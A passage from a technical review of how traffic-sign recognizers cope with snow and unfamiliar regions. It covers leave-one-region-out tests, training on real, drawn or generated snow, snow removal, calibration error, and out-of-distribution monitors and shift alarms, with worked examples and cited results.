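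Zhao and colleagues caution that the results do not show that matching images with text is the only cause. A better test would be to train two copies of one network on the same pictures, one with captions and one without, and then fine-tune both on the same signs.

### What a change of region mixes together

A sound leave-one-region-out test estimates how well a model would do in a country from which the engineers have no training images. Good results from separate models in several countries don't show this. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO*, for example, trains its detector separately for each of three countries, so its scores don't measure transfer between them.

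The test doesn't show which difference between the regions caused the errors. Signs in a new country have new designs, but the images may also differ in camera type, annotators and climate. Removing a large region also shrinks the training set more than removing a small one. If a type of sign exists only in the excluded region, an ordinary classifier has no examples to learn it from.

All six models in the table did worst on the Mapillary target, even though the training data still included images from its countries. The quality of Mapillary's photographs or labels may therefore matter more than whether a country is new. Judging from the scores, Mapillary probably supplies about a third of the test images, so the overall average only partly measures transfer to new regions.

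The 15 ordinary and self-supervised networks all scored between 87% and 90% on the Polish data, although they differ widely in size and design. They may all have failed on the same few categories, perhaps because the Polish annotators had grouped signs differently. The labels cannot simply be wrong, because CLIP and LLaVA scored above 98%. A table of errors by category would help to show whether the networks failed on the same ones.

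More tightly controlled tests could separate these causes. Researchers can isolate the effect of design by swapping the pictogram and leaving the rest of the image unchanged, as in the Austrian study. They can isolate the effect of the camera by photographing the same signs with two cameras on the same day.

### From foreign signs to snow

No study appears to have scored the same sign recognizers on both foreign signs and real snow. The results may be related, because foreign designs and snow can both affect the small details a network relies on. A network that identifies a pedestrian crossing sign only by its stripes may fail when a designer changes the stripes and also when snow covers them.

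But a network could be good at recognizing foreign designs and bad at reading partly covered signs, or the reverse. It must ignore some differences between drawings to recognize foreign designs, but it must make full use of the few visible strokes to read a partly covered 80.

The TS-1M results for small crops indirectly test whether transfer between regions predicts performance on poor images, since small crops also lack detail. CLIP scored 2.2 points lower on small crops than on the ordinary test, ResNet50 scored 4.9 points lower, and MAE, a self-supervised network, scored 8.3 points lower. In the published scores for all 19 models, accuracy on small crops has a correlation of 0.92 with average accuracy on the ten transfer targets and 0.95 with accuracy on the ordinary test. The second correlation is partly automatic, because the ordinary test set includes the small crops. Still, the results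 give little reason to think that transfer between regions predicts performance on poor images any better than ordinary accuracy does.

The Austrian study allows a similar check because it tested each change of design at five resolutions. Models trained on current Austrian signs lost 31 points at the highest resolution and 23 at the lowest when tested on the proposed signs. When they were tested on German signs, the loss was between 19 and 20 points at both resolutions. Lower resolution therefore didn't increase the loss from a change of design. However, each model had trained at the resolution used in its test, whereas a network tested on rare snow has had little or no snow in its training data.

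Lazar and colleagues tested a system on drives from around the world, and it had a low miss ratio in heavy snow. But they don't report how a detector trained only on European images did in the same snow, so the benefit of broader geographic training is unknown.

The Russian images in TS-1M could provide a more direct test. They come from the Moscow State University collection, which has spring, autumn and winter frames, so researchers could score models trained without any Russian images on each season separately. The spring and autumn scores would measure how well each model transfers to Russian designs, and the further loss in winter would measure the effect of winter conditions if the seasons had a similar mix of sign types and sizes. Transfer between countries would be a useful predictor of winter losses if the models that did best on Russian signs in spring also lost the least in winter,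 even among models with equal accuracy on the ordinary test.

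## Trials of training methods

Engineers can prepare a sign recognizer for snow in four main ways, which differ in the information about snow they require. They can train it on photographs of local signs in snow, if they have any. They can train it on images with general disturbances such as blur, which requires no information about snow. They can use software to add snow to clear training images, which requires either a formula for snow or enough snowy pictures to learn one from. Or they can leave the recognizer unchanged and remove the snow from each camera image before recognition, which requires examples of the same scene with and without snow.

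Any of these may lower accuracy in clear weather. Suppose a remedy gains g percentage points on snowy images and loses c points on clear ones, and a share s of all images is snowy. Overall accuracy then changes by

sg − (1 − s)c.

If 1 image in 1,000 is snowy, a loss of 0.015 points on clear images cancels a gain of 15 points in snow in the overall score. An engineer who compares only overall scores would therefore reject almost every remedy. It makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy in clear weather and compare the scores in snow separately.

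### Collecting snowy images

Real snow in the training images helps where engineers can get it. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, researchers trained models on real street scenes from one driving condition at a time and tested them on every condition. Training on snowy scenes worked best for snow, and the same pattern held for every other condition except fog, for which scenes of snow and rain helped more than scenes of fog. The pattern was less clear with simulated scenes, where night and rain helped most overall, so simulated snow was not a straightforward substitute for real snow.

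In a warm region, even a company with many cars would find it hard to get photographs of signs in snow. Suppose a car passes 30 signs an hour and the region gets eight hours of snow a year. One car then passes 240 signs in snow, so a type that makes up 1 in 200 signs appears about once. A hundred cars could record about 120 examples of that type in a single day, but they would all come from the same storm, with the same wind and wet snow.

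Images from a snowy country are easier to get, but they differ in other ways. Warning triangles are yellow in Sweden and white in Spain, so a network trained on images from Swedish winters and Spanish summers never sees a white triangle in snow. The snow may also differ. In warm regions it tends to fall close to freezing point, when it is wet and sticks to signs, while the dry snow of colder winters blows off more easily.

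If most of the snowy images in such a mixture show a few types of sign, a network can also learn the false rule that a white background indicates those types. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, demonstrated an extreme case by training a network on handwritten digits, with every 0 on a red background and every other digit on a blue one. When tested on digits of all kinds on red, the network classified 9.8% correctly, about the share of zeros, so it had presumably learned to answer "0" whenever the background was red.

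### Augmentation with generic disturbances

Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images with their labels unchanged. The usual alterations are easy to make and unrelated to snow. For example, *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) describes a recognizer for 35 types of Pakistani sign. Its developers expanded their dataset to 3,764 images by blurring and tilting images and changing their brightness and colour saturation. They then ran a second round of augmentation for sign types with too few examples.

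Altering an image must not change what the sign in it means. Mirroring, for instance, turns "turn left" into "turn right". Zhao and colleagues therefore restricted the alterations in TS-1M according to the directions, text and numbers on each type of sign. They also kept all copies of a photograph in the same set when they split the data into training and test images.

AugMix, a more elaborate method of generic augmentation, applies several random alterations to an image and blends the results. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested a network trained with AugMix on the rendered weather in CURE-TSR, which it had not seen in training. At the heaviest snow level, the AugMix network got about 55% of signs right, fewer than a network trained only on clear images. In the heaviest rain, the AugMix network got 29.7% right, compared with 57.9% for the clear-image network, and its calibration gap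 (between confidence and accuracy) averaged 54.6 percentage points.

The comparison may understate AugMix's performance, because the researchers left out the part of the original method that penalizes a network for producing different outputs for altered copies of the same image. They also cite their own earlier work, in which AugMix matched or beat the other methods on changes in brightness and contrast, which are probably closer to AugMix's own alterations than snow is.

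Engineers could instead choose disturbances that resemble what happens to a camera in winter. Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, simulated 13 camera failures, including ice, condensation, dirt and raindrops on the lens. They varied the strengths and patterns to produce 103 configurations and applied each one to German, Italian and Belgian sign collections. They then tested three standard networks (AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2) trained only on undamaged images.

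On undamaged images, the best single network classified 99.35% of the German signs, 99.72% of the Belgian signs and 96.03% of the Italian signs correctly. Banding, which draws lines across the image, lowered the German figure by 3 to 5 percentage points. Ice, a broken lens, noise and extreme brightness reduced accuracy more. Combining three frames kept accuracy on the German signs at 100% under six of the camera failures, including dirt and condensation, but did not significantly improve accuracy with ice.

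AlexNet was the most accurate single network under ice. Atif and colleagues mapped which parts of an image each network relied on, and found that AlexNet used details scattered across the sign, while InceptionV3 used a few details close together, which a patch of ice is more likely to cover all at once. Augmentation that hides a different part of the sign each time might therefore help by making a network rely on more of the sign.

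Two features of the test limit what it shows about snow. The researchers sorted the signs into eight or nine broad groups, so the networks probably did not have to tell a 30 speed limit from an 80. They also laid a whole picture of ice over each cropped sign. Ice on a real lens covers the whole camera image, and a distant sign would lie behind only a small, out-of-focus patch of the ice.

Atif and colleagues propose adding the damaged images to the training set as a next step, but they did not test augmentation. Researchers could use their collection to test whether generic augmentation works for snow. They could train a network on twelve of the failure types, test it on the thirteenth, and repeat this for each type. If training on dirt, rain and broken lenses reduced the errors under ice, engineers would have some reason to think they can prepare a network for snow without images of snow.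 The researchers would need to balance the training mixture, because 36 of the 103 configurations are dirt and only four are ice.

### Drawing snow on the training images

Software can also draw snow by following rules that engineers write by hand. Garg, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) did this for traffic lights in *Snowy Scenes, Clear Detections*. Their software scatters white specks of five sizes at random, adds motion blur, and blends them into the picture. They trained three detectors on a mixture of original and snowy pictures and compared them with the same detectors trained only on the originals.

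After training on images with artificial snow, the best detector, YOLOv8, raised its average precision on 600 test images from 0.238 to 0.504. The share of its detections that were correct rose from 70% to 86%, but for an older detector, YOLOv7, that share fell from 85% to 74%. YOLOv8 improved in heavy snowfall, while its versions did about equally well in light snowfall. In pictures without snow, the ordinary detector sometimes mistook car lights for traffic lights, an error the snow-trained one did not make. Some of the test images contained the same artificial snow as the training images, which favours the snow-trained detectors.

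Garg and colleagues also tested the snow-trained YOLOv8 on web pictures of rain, fog, smog and smoke, 50 of each. They report that it did better than the ordinary version, but they illustrate this with selected pictures and give no separate score for each condition, so the test is weak evidence that training on snow helps with other weather.

### Learning to draw snow from examples

A hand-written recipe produces only the snow its author thought of. Robey instead trained one network to draw snow and used its pictures to train another to recognize signs. The aim is to find the recognizer's settings θ that achieve

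min over θ of E[ max over δ of loss(f_θ(G(x, δ)), y) ].

Here x is a clear image, y its correct label, and f_θ the recognizer. G is the network that draws the snow, and δ is a short list of numbers that determines which snow it draws, from a dusting to a blizzard. The loss is high when the recognizer gives the correct label a low probability. The inner part of the formula is a search for the snow that causes the highest loss on each image. The outer part adjusts θ to minimize the average of these losses (written E). If G adds δ to the pixels and δ has to stay very small, the same formula describes training against deliberate attacks.

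G learns from clear images and snowy images, which do not have to show the same signs. It learns to separate what an image shows from features such as weather, and then to combine the sign from a clear image with the weather from a snowy one.

One step of training the recognizer goes like this:

1. The software takes a small batch of clear images, 64 in these experiments.
2. For each image, it picks several values of δ at random, and G draws a snowy version for each value.
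3. The recognizer classifies the snowy versions, and the software keeps the one with the highest loss.
4. The software adds this loss to the loss on the original clear image, so that the recognizer keeps practising on clear weather too.
5. It changes θ slightly in the direction that reduces the total.

Suppose the recognizer gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on a clear image of a 50 sign, and 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20 on three snowy versions. With the usual loss, −log p, the clear image has a loss of 0.05 and the snowy ones have losses of 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. The software keeps only the last snowy version, which has the highest loss, so the total loss is 0.05 + 1.61 = 1.66.

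One variant needs less computation because it skips the search and uses random snow. Another needs more, since it starts from one value of δ and changes it step by step in whatever direction raises the loss. Robey compared all of these on CURE-TSR. Every network trained on the same clear images and level-1 snow, and G learned from those images too, so no training image showed the heavier snow used in the test.

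| Snow level | Ordinary training | Training against attacks | Random snow from G | Worst of ten random draws | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.0% | 88.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 83.9% | 85.3% | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 72.6% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 56.1% | 68.5% | 68.4% | 58.3% |

Random snow from G added about 16 points at level 5 but only about 2 at levels 2 and 3. The gain probably comes from variety, because G can generate many kinds of snow on each sign. The ordinary network had trained on the same snowy photographs, so extra snow pictures cannot explain the gain. Searching for the most difficult snow added little or nothing, and Robey suggests that varied examples may matter more than difficult ones. He also expects that training directly on the heavier levels would have improved every network, but he did not test this.

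Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used the same kind of recognizer and G, but set G to produce snow or rain at level 2 or level 5. They trained their ordinary network only on clear images. The table shows the results at test level 5 for networks trained with level-5 weather.

| Training | Accuracy in snow | Calibration gap in snow | Accuracy in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | under 70% | over 30 points | 57.9% |
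| Random weather from G | 76.1% | about 20 points | 59.2% |
| Worst of ten random draws | 76.2% | about 20 points | 59.5% |
| Step-by-step search | 75.8% | about 20 points | 62.8% |

The three methods that use G are about equally accurate in snow. For random snow and the step-by-step search, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −1.3 to 1.9 points. The search methods need much more computation during training, since the number of passes through the networks grows with the number of draws or steps, and the researchers used ten. There therefore seems to be little reason to use the search for snow. None of the methods slows recognition in the car, because the finished recognizer is the same size in every case. Calibration improved with all three methods but was still poor.

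Training with heavier snow or rain helped in some tests and hurt in others. Compared with level-2 training, training with level-5 snow raised accuracy in level-5 snow by 2 to 3 points but made calibration slightly worse in light snow. In the heaviest rain test, the step-by-step search scored 70.2% after level-2 training and 62.8% after level-5 training, possibly because the heaviest drawn rain hid so much of the sign that the recognizer had little to learn from.

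*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) reports that training from scratch on heavy rain failed. The researchers instead started with a network trained in the ordinary way and increased the rain in stages, from 25 to 50 to 100 mm an hour. They wanted a single network for all weather, including clear days, so that the car would not have to measure the rain to choose a network.

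Whether training with G reduces accuracy in clear weather is less certain, because Robey's comparison starts at level 2 and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues show accuracy on clear images only on a graph. At snow level 2, training with G did not reduce accuracy in either study. Robey did find losses with other mild disturbances. At level 2 of colour loss, the worst-of-ten method scored 85.0% against 88.4% for ordinary training, and at level 2 of haze, the step-by-step search scored 75.8% against 89.0%. Random draws lost only about 1 point in both cases, which is another reason to prefer this simpler method.

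Robey and colleagues trained a separate model of image variation (G) and a separate recognizer for each disturbance, so their results do not show how well a recognizer trained on snow works in haze or rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues did not test this in their comparison either.

### Borrowing snow from another country

Because G doesn't need snowy and clear pictures of the same signs, engineers in a warm region might be able to train it on pictures from abroad and use it to add snow to pictures of local signs. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the closest evidence concerns brightness, which is simpler than snow. Robey trained G to change the brightness of German sign photographs, then used it to train a recognizer on the Belgian signs in CURE-TSR. On darkened signs, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 73.0% with a single random draw. On overexposed signs, the same method left accuracy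 almost unchanged (66.0% before and 65.9% after), but the step-by-step search raised it to 72.8%.

The clear and snowy pictures used to train G should come from the same country. If the clear pictures are Spanish and the snowy ones Swedish, G may learn to turn warning triangles yellow when it adds snow. With suitable pictures, G can also correct false rules that a network would otherwise learn. In Robey's experiment with red and blue backgrounds, a network trained with a G that changes background colour classified 97.5% of the digits on red backgrounds correctly, compared with 9.8% without G.

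Image generators trained on huge collections of web pictures may make it unnecessary to collect a special set of snow images. *Diffusion-Based Image Augmentation for Semantic Segmentation in Outdoor Robotics* (2025) describes using one to add snowy ground to training images for outdoor robots, and suggests extending the method to the surrounding landscape. That extension could give traffic-sign images the white verges and trees that software for drawing snowflakes leaves out. The researchers have not yet measured whether the added snow improves recognition.

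### Removing snow before recognition

Snow removal leaves the recognizer unchanged and tries to give it the clear images it trained on. Liu, Jaw and colleagues (2017), in *DesnowNet*, do this by running the masking formula for translucent cover backwards. For each pixel x of the snowy image, their network estimates the colour of the snow, a, and how opaque it is, z, from 0 to 1. The clear pixel is then

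y = (x − az)/(1 − z).

In the masking example, with a dark digit (40), pale field (220) and snow (230), the formula restores the digit and field exactly at z = 0.5. At z = 0.95, the camera records 220.5 for the digit and 229.5 for the field, a difference of only 9. The formula restores the full difference of 180 but also multiplies camera noise by 20, so an error of 3 brightness levels becomes 60. The digit is therefore no easier to tell apart from the noise than before. Removing snow mainly helps by turning an unfamiliar image into a familiar one, and training on snowy images could provide the same benefit.

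At z = 1, the formula would divide by zero, because the pixel contains no information about what is behind the snow. A second part of the network then fills in the pixel from its surroundings. This is reasonable for a flake on a plain part of a sign, where the surrounding colour is almost certainly right.

Snow covering a sign may hide the stroke that distinguishes an 80 from a 30, and the restoration network can only guess what to draw there. A wrong guess may be worse than no restoration, because the recognizer receives a clean picture of a 30 with no indication that anything was missing.

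In an example from Liu and colleagues, Google's image-labelling service gave a picture of a snowy street labels such as "blizzard". After their network removed the snow, the labels included "pedestrian" and "vehicle". A single chosen picture is little evidence about recognition. Ahmed and colleagues provide better evidence for signs. Their restoration system doubled the share of signs found across clear video and five simulated disturbances, but it had been trained on those disturbances.

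In clear weather, a snow-removal network could also do harm by mistaking a small white symbol on a blue sign for a flake and painting it blue. Ahmed and colleagues identify the disturbance first, which should reduce this risk if the identification is right. A single restoration network for all weather avoids that step, but Galshetwar, Hambarde and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Clear Roads, Clear Vision* that learning several kinds of restoration together often involves trade-offs in performance.

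The survey also lists the amount of computing required as a problem, because the car has to restore each image before detecting signs. One specialized chip removes snow in real time from images of 640 by 480 pixels, but distant signs would be tiny at that resolution. Paired pictures of the same real scene with and without snow are scarce, so developers train most systems on simulated snow. DesnowNet's training data, for instance, uses 5,800 basic patterns of snow particles.

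### From flakes to covered signs

When a method models snow, its examples determine which kinds of snow it prepares for. The recipe by Garg and colleagues, the snow in CURE-TSR and the patterns for DesnowNet all represent mainly falling snow rather than snow that covers signs. A set of real snowy photographs will also contain few heavily covered signs if annotators discard the signs they can't identify, and the generator G will then rarely learn to draw them.

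Training on falling snow may not prepare a network for snow-covered signs. In *SnowyLane*, adding artificial snowfall had little effect on lane detection, while snow on the road was a serious problem for camera networks that had not trained on winter scenes. These results concern lanes rather than signs, but they suggest that falling snow and snow on a surface can be quite separate problems.

Engineers could use Robey's method to combine two kinds of snow in one picture, applying one image-altering model (G) to draw a crust on the sign and then another to add flakes in front of it. Robey applied one G for brightness and another for contrast to the same pictures of house numbers, and accuracy improved by nearly 25% over ordinary training.

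But the method assumes that G never changes the correct label. If a crust of snow hides the first digit of a speed limit, training the recognizer to answer "80" teaches it only that 80 is common. The search for the worst snow makes this problem worse because it favours such images. One solution is to give them their own label, "speed limit, number unreadable".

A fairly small trial could show how much training on falling snow helps a recognizer read snow-covered signs. Researchers would train one recognizer on clear signs, one on signs seen through falling snow, one on snow-covered signs and one on both kinds of snow. They would test all four on clear signs, falling snow, snow cover and a disturbance absent from all the training, such as haze. If the recognizer trained on falling snow did no better on covered signs than the one trained on clear signs, engineers would need examples of snow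 cover. Snow cover may be easier to reuse from another country's photographs than the whole photographs, because its shape should depend much more on the wind and the sign plate than on what is printed underneath. An engineer in Spain could trace the snow in photographs of a few hundred Swedish signs and paste it onto photographs of Spanish ones.

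## Whether a system can tell that a sign image is unfamiliar

Training on snow prepares a recognizer only for the kinds of snow in its training images. For other kinds, engineers can add a monitor, software that runs beside the recognizer and warns when an image is unlike the training data. Researchers call such an image an out-of-distribution input. The simplest monitor warns when the recognizer's confidence is low, but a recognizer can be wrong with high confidence.

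### Why a classifier can be wrong and confident

A classifier gives each known sign type k a raw score z_k. It usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the known types. Suppose there are three types, and an image scores 6 for "30", 2 for "80" and 1 for "50". The probability of "30" is then 97.6%. Another image might score −4, −8 and −9, which suggests a poor match with all three types, yet "30" again gets 97.6%. Only the differences between the scores matter, so the result ranks the known types against one another and does not measure how familiar the image is.

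Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using the raw scores instead doesn't solve the problem. Training a network only to tell trucks from cars doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network may confidently label it a truck. Similarly, a sign classifier may tell 30 from 80 by whether the first digit is open on the left. Snow over the left edge of an 8 makes it look open, and training didn't require the classifier to learn the difference between snow and bare paint.

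Researchers also define "unfamiliar" in different ways. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a benchmark that counts altered images of known classes as familiar, so flagging a snowy 50 sign would count as an error. That makes sense if the recognizer still reads the sign correctly. For driving, it seems more useful to ask whether the monitor flags the images the recognizer gets wrong.

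### Calibration error

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To measure calibration, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented classifier with 100 predictions in each kind of weather:

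| Stated confidence | Clear: predictions | Clear: right | Snow: predictions | Snow: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 76 (95%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| 75% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 40 | 22 (55%) |

The calibration error is zero in clear weather and 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 20 = 29 percentage points in snow. Accuracy falls from 91% in clear weather to 58% in snow, but average confidence falls only from 91% to 87%.

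A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful warnings. If the classifier gave every snowy sign 58% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but those scores would not help identify which 42 answers were wrong.

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, measured calibration on real winter images. They trained networks on crops that each showed one main road object from seven classes, such as car, pedestrian or traffic sign. The winter images came from drives in the Waterloo region of Canada, mostly during snowfall. For rain and fog, they used software to add the weather to the ordinary test images. The table shows their most robust network and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained copies.

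| Test images | One network: accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Ensemble: accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 1.1 | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Canadian winter | 92.8% | 1.0 | 95.7% | 0.8 |
| Light fog | 91.2% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |
| Light rain | 85.0% | 1.9 | 88.1% | 1.8 |
| Heavy fog | 83.0% | 3.3 | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Heavy rain | 72.9% | 3.2 | 77.5% | 1.3 |

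These calibration errors are far smaller than the gap of more than 30 points that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found in the heaviest rendered snow. One likely reason is that the networks Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested had trained on clear images, while about 8% of the training images used by Diet and colleagues already showed snow and a similar share showed rain. The Canadian results are therefore weak evidence about regions where snow is rare. The Canadian images also contained only cars and pedestrians. The simulated rain and fog images included signs, but as a single class, so the networks never had to distinguish one speed limit from another.

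### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold rejects every prediction whose confidence is below a set level. With a threshold of 90%, the invented classifier accepts 80 clear signs and gets 4 of them wrong. In snow it accepts 60 signs and gets 24 wrong, so the error rate among accepted signs rises from 5% to 40%. An engineer who chose the threshold using summer images would not expect this increase.

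Detectors have the same difficulty. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) tested a detector that kept only boxes scoring at least 0.5. It missed 25% of Belgian signs in ordinary images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Bringing the miss rate in rain or fog back to about 25% would have required accepting every box the detector proposed.

Recent results on unfamiliar classes are no better. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 general image classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images as familiar. On average, the classifiers also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar images. These images showed new kinds of object rather than known objects in bad weather, so the figure may not apply to snow.

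The Indian night-driving study *Beyond Benchmarks* found a similar weakness in traffic-sign recognition. Its recognizer labelled 75% of signs correctly in dense city traffic but only 37% in the video with unfamiliar sign designs and types. Detection declined less, with average precision falling from 73% to 59%. The main failure was that the software confidently misclassified sign types outside its training set, even though it had an "unknown" label.

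An "unknown" label works only if its training examples resemble what the system later encounters. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then recognized bottles and cans as "other" but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines. Snow-covered signs are more alike than unfamiliar objects in general, so a narrow label such as "speed limit, number unreadable" is more likely to work than a general "unknown".

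### Distance from the training data

Just before it scores the sign types, a network reduces the image to a list of numbers, called its features. A monitor can measure how far the features f(x) of a new image x lie from those of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance

d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature list for sign type c and Σ describes how much the features normally vary. A difference counts for less in a direction where training images already vary a lot. If the smallest distance to any type exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises a warning.

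This distance helps only if the network's features differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect dogs, which were unfamiliar. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher distance than a random familiar one. The score was 0.537, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, because training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. *CORE* (2026) reports that the performance of feature-based monitors varied more between network architectures than that of other kinds of monitor.

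Results are better for weather that affects the whole image. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) describes tests on street scenes with different amounts of fog. Light fog was hard to detect but did little harm, and detection improved as the fog harmed the networks' performance more. The same might be true of heavy falling snow. A narrow strip of snow on one digit would probably still be hard to detect, because it changes very little of the image, but it can make one number look like another.

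A monitor can also check whether its predictions about a sign are consistent with each other. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) describes separate networks that predict the type, colour and shape of German signs, combined with rules about which colour and shape each type should have. The simplest version had an AUROC above 0.86. If snow hides a sign's red ring, the predictions might break a rule and trigger a warning. But speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 have the same colours and shape, so these rules can't detect when one is mistaken for the other.

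Training for robustness may weaken such monitors. Training with artificial snow teaches a recognizer to give the same answer with and without snow, which can make the features of snowy and clear signs more alike. Li, Lu and colleagues point out this conflict between ignoring a change and detecting it. Using a separate network for the monitor would avoid some of the conflict. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes a detector that learns to recognize when an image is degraded, but it assesses the image as a whole and does not predict whether a particular bounding box is correct.

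### Alarms that build up evidence

Because one odd image may be chance, a run of twenty is better evidence that conditions have changed. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß (2023) combined successive predictions for traffic signs and found that this improved both accuracy and the uncertainty estimates.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built an alarm with a limit on false warnings. At each step, their software pairs a new image with an older one, and a small network guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time. After n guesses, of which S are right, the evidence is

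M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

A right guess multiplies M by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. Without a shift, right and wrong guesses are equally likely, so the multipliers average to 1 and M does not grow on average. The chance of M ever reaching 100 is then at most 1 in 100, and the researchers set the alarm to go off when M reaches 100.

They tested it on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to stay on the runway centreline as day turned to night. Their alarm took 14.45 steps on average to go off, compared with 37.44 and 161.18 for two older methods. The minimum possible was 13 steps, because even an unbroken run of right guesses needs that many to reach 100. In 300 runs without a shift, there were two false alarms.

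Another test resembles snow cover more closely. A robot steered towards a docking target, and the researchers stuck another white strip over it after each attempt. The alarm went off at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. The older methods gave no warning before the failure.

Each step in these tests was a whole taxi run or docking attempt, because images from the same run are too alike to count as separate evidence. A car that treated each drive as a step would need at least 13 drives, and the snow may have melted by then. A fleet could be much faster because, as Luo and colleagues note, each robot can count as a separate run. They don't intend the method for sudden, isolated events, such as one snow-covered sign on an otherwise clear road.

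Rare snow delays the alarm further because M usually falls during a long ordinary period. A right and a wrong guess together multiply M by 0.79. After 100 ordinary images with 50 right guesses, M is about 0.000006, and it then takes 44 right guesses in a row for M to reach 100. Engineers could restart the count, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Recent methods still have this problem. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports that the median delay of one such alarm grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary samples.

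Some alarms add each new image to their comparison set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that images from after a shift can then make later ones seem normal. Its method keeps the comparison set fixed and still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the fixed set contains only summer images, however, autumn leaves may set off the alarm without harming sign recognition, because they are also a real shift.

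Software that steadies a recognizer's output can also suppress warnings that a sign is unfamiliar. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the system locks a sign's label once at least three of the last five observations agree with enough confidence, and then ignores any "unknown" results for that sign. Locking was part of a design that raised accuracy in city traffic by about 10 points. But if snow makes an 80 look like a 30 for the first few observations, the system can lock the wrong label, and then only another sign type with clearly higher confidence can replace it.

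### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a share s of images is snow-affected, and a monitor flags a share r of those and a share f of all other images. The share of alarms that are real is

sr / (sr + (1 − s)f).

In a region where 1 image in 1,000 is affected, a monitor with r = 95% and f = 5% flags 95 of the 100 affected images in every 100,000. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 others, so only about 1.9% of its alarms are real. On a day when half the images are affected, 95% of the same monitor's alarms are real. The last column of the table shows a weaker monitor that catches 40% of affected images, roughly the upper limit implied by the average result for new classes in the tests by Li, Lu and colleagues.

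| Share of images affected | Real alarms if the monitor catches 95% | Real alarms if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 89% |

If snow affects 1 in 1,000 images, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. It is probably easier to give the monitor information about when snow is likely. Hodge and colleagues argue that monitoring has to cover the environmental context as well as the data. If 2% of images are taken in air cold enough for snow, and these include all the affected images, then 1 in 20 of the cold-weather images is affected. Ignoring alarms in warm air would leave 95 real alarms and 95 false ones per 100,000 images. A forecast or a report from another car could further raise the expected share of affected images.

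Lowering the alarm threshold when snow is likely and raising it otherwise is better than using a strict temperature rule. Snow can stay on a sign for hours after the air warms up, and the monitor should still detect mud or a foreign design in July.

Combining recent images also helps if the monitor's errors on them are independent. Suppose snow affects either all of three neighbouring signs or none of them. If the system warns only when the monitor flags all three, 87% of its warnings are correct even when snow affects only 1 in 1,000 such groups, and it still catches 86% of the affected groups. Three frames of the same sign are much weaker evidence, because a faded sign may cause a false alarm in every frame. Even separate signs share some causes of error, such as a dirty lens or low sun.

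An alarm correctly triggered by snow also doesn't mean that the recognizer misread the sign. If the recognizer still reads 70% of snowy signs correctly, and the monitor flags right and wrong readings equally often, fewer than a third of the alarms on the half-snowy day are for misread signs. Too many unnecessary warnings could lead a driver to ignore them.

### What a warning leaves unknown

A warning from one of these monitors, or from a readability classifier like Qualcomm's, that a sign is unreadable does not show whether the speed limit is 30 or 80. The vehicle still needs a speed, and its response depends on rules outside the monitor.

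Most of these monitors also need the detector to find the sign first. Rahman and colleagues tried to warn of missed signs by training a second network to detect traces of them in the detector's internal features. With the alarm set to catch 80% of the misses, about 90% of its warnings were correct in ordinary Belgian images and 77% in simulated fog. But the test appears to include only misses that left a trace in those features.

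If snow completely covers a sign and the trees behind it, the image may contain no trace of the sign for the classifier or the missed-sign alarm to process. A monitor that checks the whole image might still detect the snow, but not the sign.

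## Driverless services and driver assistance in snow

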